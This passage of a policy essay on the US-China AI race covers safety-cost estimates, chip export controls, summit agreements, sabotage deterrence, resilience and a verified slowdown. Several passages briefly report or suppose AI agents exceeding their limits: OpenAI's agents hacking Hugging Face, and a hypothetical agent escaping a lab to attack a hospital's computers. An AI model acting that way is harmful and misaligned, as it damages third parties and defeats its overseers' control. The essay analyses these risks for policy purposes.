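The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan expects no slowdown from it. A strict board committee could still delay a release until the company fixed a problem. If all the signatories did this, careful companies would fall less far behind. But a company can't tell how strict its rivals' committees are unless somebody publishes the results, so each has reason to fear that the others are moving faster.

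On 30 November, Altman and Brockman addressed speed more directly by proposing that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. As Constantin reports, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

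### What safety costs in months

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) estimated how much safety rules would reduce the American lead in AI. The main bills then under discussion required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous capabilities. Alexander thought the tests might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for future rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. By his estimate, an American compute advantage of 10 to 1 would fall to about 9.8 to 1.

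Alexander also assumes that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years, which makes it possible to convert the cost into time. If tenfold compute is worth *T* months and safety raises costs by a fraction *c*, the time lost is

*T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*).

| Added cost | Time lost if *T* is 12 months | Time lost if *T* is 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 3 days |
| 2% | 3 days | 6 days |
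| 10% | 2 weeks | 1 month |
| 20% | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 100% | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

Even these figures may be too high. The United States has had roughly ten times China's compute, but its models have been only about seven months ahead on average. If *T* is 7 months, a 20 percent increase in cost shortens the lead by about two and a half weeks.

Critics can object that such rules will lead to heavier ones. Alexander accepts that the real cost could be 10 percent, and that ten such rules might decide a close race. Ten successive increases of 10 percent would multiply costs by 2.6 and, on his assumptions, shorten the lead by five to ten months. But he argues that safety rules could also lengthen the lead by making laboratories harder to rob and chips harder to smuggle. He compares the rules with proposals to sell advanced chips to China, which he says could cut the compute advantage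 to about 2 to 1. By the same formula, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months.

A more serious objection is that Alexander's estimate covers paperwork and tests, but a company that takes test results seriously sometimes has to stop. OpenAI's two-week pause was longer than the six days at the top of his range. Its monitoring overhead is also far above 2 percent, though the 20 percent figure applies only to the compute it monitors. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have set OpenAI back about another month. Acting on safety problems therefore seems to delay a company by weeks or a few months, rather than days. The United States could absorb that delay and stay ahead of China, which it leads by six to nine months, but OpenAI might lose its place to Anthropic or Google.

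### American rivals and Chinese rivals

Most of these decisions concerned competition between American companies. Google rushed out Bard in response to OpenAI and Microsoft. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public because neither OpenAI nor Google was selling an equivalent. If either had been, China's distance from the frontier would not have helped Anthropic.

Chinese competition mattered more directly in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model and Altman said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This fits Anthropic's argument that companies will skip precautions if Chinese laboratories are close behind. But bringing a release forward doesn't show that OpenAI tested it less, and events in 2026 fit the argument badly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 convinced many people in July that China had nearly caught up, yet OpenAI slowed down in August, evidently because it was more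 worried about the Hugging Face attack than about Moonshot.

These cases cannot establish that a lead makes companies careful or that losing one makes them careless. Several things changed at once in each case, and the companies themselves supplied much of the evidence. A developer that quietly cut its testing and had no accident would not appear here. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a company may get ahead by testing less or fall behind by shelving a model.

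Comparing many releases would help more than adding a few famous cases. For each model, a company would have to publish when training and safety testing ended, what the tests delayed, and how far ahead it believed it was at the time. Researchers could then see whether the same company tests for longer when its lead grows, after accounting for how capable the model is and how much of the testing is automated. The auditors in the White House Accord could collect this information, but the signatories did not agree to publish it.

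## Government policy: widening the lead, bargaining from it, or doing without it

Companies can use a lead, but governments can also change its size by controlling exports and negotiating with other states. Since 2022, American administrations have mostly tried to widen the US lead over China, with occasional talks between the two countries about AI risks. Researchers outside government have proposed strategies that would still make sense if the lead disappeared.

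### Widening the lead

American export policy used to aim at keeping rivals a couple of generations behind in important technologies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this "sliding scale" in September 2022. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022) that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips, but he did not say how large a lead would be enough. He called computing a "force multiplier" because it speeds up progress in many other fields. He also thought sanctions on Russia showed that export controls could wear an opponent down, since Russia had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment.

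Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the government barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and were legal to sell. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s. A year after the first ban, the government banned the A800 and H800 too, and Nvidia designed the H20, which was poor at training models but good at running them.

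| Date | Main changes to the controls |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden bans the best AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Biden extends the ban to the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Biden restricts the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | Biden issues limits for most of the world, which Trump drops in May before they take effect |
| April 2025 | Trump blocks the H20 |
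| July and August 2025 | Trump allows the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump allows the much faster H200 in return for 25 percent |
| November 2026 | Trump tightens the controls again |

Allowing H200 sales to China brought back something close to the sliding scale. The H200 was a generation older than the Blackwell chips that American companies were buying, and Trump kept Blackwell and its successor out of China. Officials argued that Chinese developers who rely on American chips have less reason to build their own. On that theory, the leader gains most from its lead by selling to the follower, while Sullivan's theory implies that it should sell as little as possible. China's government weakened the case for selling by discouraging its companies from buying the H20.

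*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published by the Trump administration in July 2025, compares AI to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It therefore combines faster development at home with exports of complete American AI systems to allies. Its more than 90 measures include faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, better enforcement of the chip controls and more research on understanding and controlling AI models. The research would use some of the lead for safety, but the plan sets no point at which developers should slow down for that purpose.

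The controls also gave China a reason to retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, and both governments then suspended their newest restrictions for a year. The suspended American rule would have extended export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China was behind in chips and AI, but it could still make the United States suspend one of its tools for staying ahead.

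Supporters of the controls can answer that the United States kept the most important ones. China had also been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, so the controls did not start its push for independence, though they probably made it more urgent. Rare earths will give China less power as other countries open mines and refineries, but that will take years. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Washington was still trying to restore normal supplies in September 2026.

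Sullivan now describes a lead more cautiously. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he criticises the assumption that America's technological lead over China was "durable, perhaps even self-sustaining". On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he summed up the later Biden years as "compete like hell", combined with intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. Under that approach, a large lead would be useful even without victory, because it would provide security while diplomats manage the rivalry.

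### Talks under Biden

Bargaining from a lead makes sense if China would make concessions to narrow the gap, or in return for an American promise not to use its advantage. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, and the talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the meeting ended without a joint statement.

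Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted that rule for itself in 2022, and neither government had shown any wish to let a computer launch missiles. Both governments therefore gave up little by making the statement, although later negotiators could build on it.

China had also co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI at the United Nations that year, and the United States had co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. In both cases the follower gained about as much as the leader.

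### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their May summit in Beijing produced new channels for talks, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of those channels uncertain. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive, saying the summit had made discussion of AI more pragmatic.

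Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" from AI with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). On 20 September he proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The talks left out chip controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

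The visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Trump and Xi agreed to:

- hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November;
- set up a communication channel for AI incidents;
- sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts on AI, which are nearly identical. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", as Trump prefers, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but China's text calls it AI.

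An incident channel could be useful even between countries that distrust each other. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese hospital's computers, China might take it for an attack by the American government unless somebody in Washington explained quickly. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. A company might also hide an accident from its own government.

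Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that the talks must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, although the United States had tightened its chip controls shortly before (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that they had also agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should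 involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

That pledge is much broader than the one Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because a person could be involved in the decision by studying each target for an hour or by approving a hundred targets in a minute. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said, more generally, that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control.

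### Whether being ahead brought concessions

If a lead gives the United States bargaining power, China should have accepted terms it would have refused from an equal. The record contains no clear example of this. The promises of 2024 and 2026 apply equally to both countries, and none of them slows China's research. The United States proposed the incident channel, but China did not have to be pressed into accepting it.

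The timing also fits the theory badly. The Geneva talks failed in 2024, when most people thought China was well behind. The two governments agreed on much more in the autumn of 2026, just after Kimi K3 had convinced many observers that the gap had almost closed. However, China's progress need not explain the change. AI had also become more frightening by then, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that summer, and both governments were trying to preserve a trade truce.

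The United States did gain something from its lead in chips in 2025. That July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it had used Nvidia's H20 chip as leverage in trade talks, in which it was seeking supplies of rare earths. China evidently valued access to American chips, but the United States traded that access for minerals and money instead of safety rules.

Anthropic's claim that a large lead makes safety talks go better therefore remains largely untested. To test it, the United States would have to offer China something that only a leader can offer, such as more chips or a slowdown, in return for inspections or limits on development. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the big disputes that the November summit left open. Without such an offer, China has little reason to accept terms that bind it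 more tightly than they bind the United States.

One objection to the offer is that chips are hard to take back. If China broke a safety agreement a year after receiving a million chips, it would still have them. The United States could reduce that risk by delivering the chips in small batches, each after an inspection, or by renting China computing time in data centres outside its borders and cutting it off after a violation. China would then worry that the United States might cut it off for other reasons. The Baruch Plan failed over the same problem, with each side wanting the other to take the irreversible step first.

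### The AI Act and the power to set norms

The European Union is well behind the frontier, so its AI Act is a good test of whether the countries with the best models write the rules. The Act came into force in August 2024, and since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

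OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply with its AI law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No American federal law imposed similar duties. The EU could impose these duties without having a leading laboratory because the companies want to sell to its roughly 450 million people. South Korea has since brought in an AI law that, like the EU's, puts heavier duties on riskier uses.

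But the EU's market gives it influence only over products that companies want to sell there, so the EU cannot stop the Chinese police from using a Chinese model. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does little about a powerful model that a company uses privately outside Europe. These cases matter most for Anthropic's argument because Anthropic worries about surveillance and military power.

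Being behind has also made the EU less willing to regulate. Its governments worried that the AI Act would hold back European companies, and an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. A bloc can write rules without a capability lead, but it may find them harder to keep if it thinks they caused it to fall behind.

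China has also proposed AI rules while in second place. Its regulations for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, a year before the AI Act came into force. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that October. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its plan to win the race, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to host in Shanghai. China presents these proposals as a way to share AI with poorer countries and prevent a few countries and companies from monopolising it.

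These proposals suit China because a country that is behind gains from rules that favour access and open technology. The Soviet proposal to ban atomic bombs similarly suited a country that had none. China can also offer other governments open-weight models, so its influence does not depend on having the best model.

Since Trump returned to office, the United States has hardly tried to use its lead to write international rules. It refused to sign the Paris AI summit declaration in February 2025, which China signed, and Stan reports that it has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. Its lead may help it keep global rules weak, which is a kind of influence over norms. But Anthropic wants stronger rules on dangerous uses, and somebody would first have to propose them.

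### Trump on guardrails and China

Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 ranged from dismissing AI's risks to accepting some limits. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, he was reluctant to add guardrails during Xi's visit later that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

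By early November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). On 19 November, the day he agreed on minimum guardrails with Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

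The consistent part of Trump's position is that a guardrail must not make the United States lose its lead. Taken literally, that rules out very little. By Scott Alexander's method, if ten times as much compute is worth seven months, even a requirement that doubled the cost of training would shorten the lead by only about two months. Trump could therefore accept much stricter rules than he has without letting China overtake the United States, and a rule that China also followed would shorten the lead even less.

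### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes that countries stop each other from turning a lead into dominance. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Six weeks earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer. The paper warns that a government crash programme to win would provoke China.

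Hendrycks and his co-authors call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would work as follows:

1. Each country watches the other's largest AI projects through spies, satellites and hacking.
2. If one country seems close to a superintelligence that it alone would control, its rival secretly sabotages the project, for example by corrupting a training run.
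3. If that fails, the rival moves on to open cyberattacks on power supplies or data centres, and finally to bombing them.
4. Because both countries expect this, neither attempts a sprint for dominance.

The paper argues that this threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable. It recommends agreeing in advance on which actions lead to which responses, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that could reassure a worried rival. The United States would also compete in chips and military AI and keep dangerous technology from terrorists. A moderate lead would still be useful under this strategy, but a country that tried to make its lead decisive would be attacked before it succeeded.

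The threat is credible only if the rival believes that a lead could become permanent. Let *q* be the chance that the project would bring lasting dominance, *V* the harm this would do to the rival, *s* the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *K* the expected cost of sabotage, including the risk of war. Sabotage makes sense if

*qsV* > *K*.

Suppose *V* is 100, *s* is 0.6 and *K* is 10. If *q* is 0.5, the left side is 30, which is more than *K*, so the rival attacks. If *q* is 0.05 because the rival expects to catch up soon, the left side is 3 and the rival does not attack. A government that believes leads are temporary has no good reason to make the threat and has less to fear from a sprint.

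Even a government that believes a lead in AI can be decisive would struggle to know when to sabotage a rival's project. It can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the harm occurs. AI progress is gradual, and the decisive step might be a new training method that satellites can't detect. If an intelligence explosion took a few months, the warning might come too late. Acting on a false alarm could start a war over a project that was never going to bring dominance.

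Defenders can reply that a rival could start with a small, deniable attack instead of bombs. Such an attack costs less, and the rival could use it with less certainty to warn the victim to slow down. That helps with the first attack, but sabotage only delays a project, so the rival would have to keep repeating it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Reassurance addresses the false alarms, because each government would help the other see that no sprint was under way.

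### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that countries may race to AGI because they expect whoever gets there first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, and their strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it.

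The strategy draws on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War. A government whose missiles could all be destroyed in a surprise attack had to consider launching them at the first warning. Once it had missiles on submarines, which could survive an attack, it could wait and decide afterwards how to respond, and its enemy gained less by attacking.

If the United States applied this approach to AI, it would make its data centres, power supplies and networks harder to disable. It would also develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, even if an adversary had them first. A short lead would then be worth less to both sides, because China would gain less from a surprise attack and American leaders who learned that China was a few months ahead would not have to respond in panic.

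To withstand a Chinese lead in hacking, a government would have to pay for repairs to software that nobody owns and keep spare equipment for services that could not be repaired in time. Project Glasswing, in which open-source volunteers fell behind on repairs, gives some idea of what this would take. Jackson (2026) similarly argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to competing in AI.

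This is the most robust of the strategies if leads are short, because it requires neither an agreement with China nor an accurate estimate of the gap. Stronger software and power grids would also help against criminals and accidents. The strategy would fail if AGI could produce weapons faster than anyone could develop defences, or if an intelligence explosion gave the leader an advantage too large for others to withstand. Frelinger and Mueller could answer that the preparation would still be worthwhile, because it would give more time to respond in a slower crisis and leave most other options open.

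Rideout's larger gap is that it does not prevent loss of control. Resilience limits the damage an escaped AI can do, but it does not stop American laboratories from rushing to build an AI that could escape. Rideout removes one reason for governments to push the laboratories to hurry, but the companies would still race each other for customers.

Rideout also conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. A data centre that can survive an attack helps a country ride out a crisis, but it weakens the rival's threat to stop a dangerous project. If the United States hardened its data centres, China might decide it had to strike before the work was finished. The United States could reduce that risk by hardening power grids and hospitals first and opening its largest AI projects to inspection.

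### A verified slowdown

The most ambitious proposal would replace the race with an agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen. In the plan, a lead is useful mainly as something to trade for a safer agreement.

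Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, told Axios in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The main steps are:

1. The United States and China make the deal outlined earlier, with its ban on a rapid intelligence explosion and its inspections, and set up a joint system of regulation, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan's linchpin.
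2. Researchers use the extra years to solve alignment, while governments spread the benefits and prevent a small group from taking control.
3. Developers build superintelligence only after that work, in about 2040.

Plan A would allow a great deal of progress even during the slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox describe economic growth in that period as "roughly doubling every year". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers", though supporters of faster AI progress had already dismissed his warnings as doomsaying.

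The hardest problem is cheating. Large training runs need many chips, a lot of electricity and specialised buildings, and few companies can make the best chips, so inspectors would have a good chance of finding a large secret project. But better software reduces the number of chips a project needs. If the gain continues to equal a doubling of compute every six months, a hidden site with 1 percent of the world's declared chips could match what all of them could do at the start after

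6 × log₂(100) ≈ 40 months.

After ten years, about one millionth of the chips would be enough. Inspectors would therefore have to keep getting better, or the agreement would also have to slow software research. It probably would, because developers find better methods by running large experiments. A hidden site would also have to make or steal its own discoveries. Even so, a ten-year agreement would need to do more than count chips.

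Plan A would keep the participants at similar levels and give each a way to destroy the other's new computing capacity. This is its answer to Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection that such treaties are unstable. A participant that cheated would have to gain a decisive lead before its rival noticed. That is unlikely if the rival finds out within weeks, but quite possible if a secret project goes undetected for two years.

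Neither government is close to accepting Plan A. The agreements of 2026 cover talks, incidents and human involvement, and Kratsios has ruled out global governance. Another obstacle is that China may not see the same danger. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that China's policymakers are not aiming at AGI. This makes a deal easier in one way, since China would be giving up something it is not pursuing. But China would also have to admit inspectors in return for protection from a risk it may consider mainly American.

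The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods could be first steps, because officials in each country would learn how the other measures dangerous capabilities. The two countries would need to agree on what counts as an incident before they could agree on what counts as an intelligence explosion.

### Which beliefs support which strategy

A government can combine some of these strategies. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to turn polarised arguments about AGI into work on concrete plans, including a security system that keeps competing countries stable. Resilience is compatible with almost any policy towards China. Chip controls could support a slowdown if the United States offered to relax them in return for inspections. But the longer the controls last, the more chips China will make for itself, and American export records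 will not show where those chips are.

In other combinations, the policies work against each other. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the chip curbs of November 2026 were already straining the improved relations that the AI dialogue depends on. A government that calls AI a race that one country will win will also find it harder to persuade its rival that it will share the benefits.

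| Belief about a lead | Strategy it supports | Where the strategy is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| It can become permanent, and the United States can get there safely | Widen it as fast as possible | Developers lose control of the AI, or China attacks first |
| It can become permanent, but no country should be allowed to try | Deter a sprint by threatening sabotage | A false alarm starts a war, or the warning comes too late |
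| It buys useful time for safety and defence | Widen it through chip controls and better security, then slow down | The government never decides to slow down |
| It makes China willing to bargain | Trade chips or restraint for inspections and limits | China waits until it has caught up |
| It lets the leader set norms | Share technology and market access with countries that accept the rules | The leader proposes no rules, or China offers a cheaper alternative |
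| It fades quickly and leaves little behind | Prepare to ride out a rival's lead | AI weapons improve faster than defences |
| It is worth less than a lower risk of losing control of AI | Trade it for a verified slowdown | A secret project escapes the inspectors |
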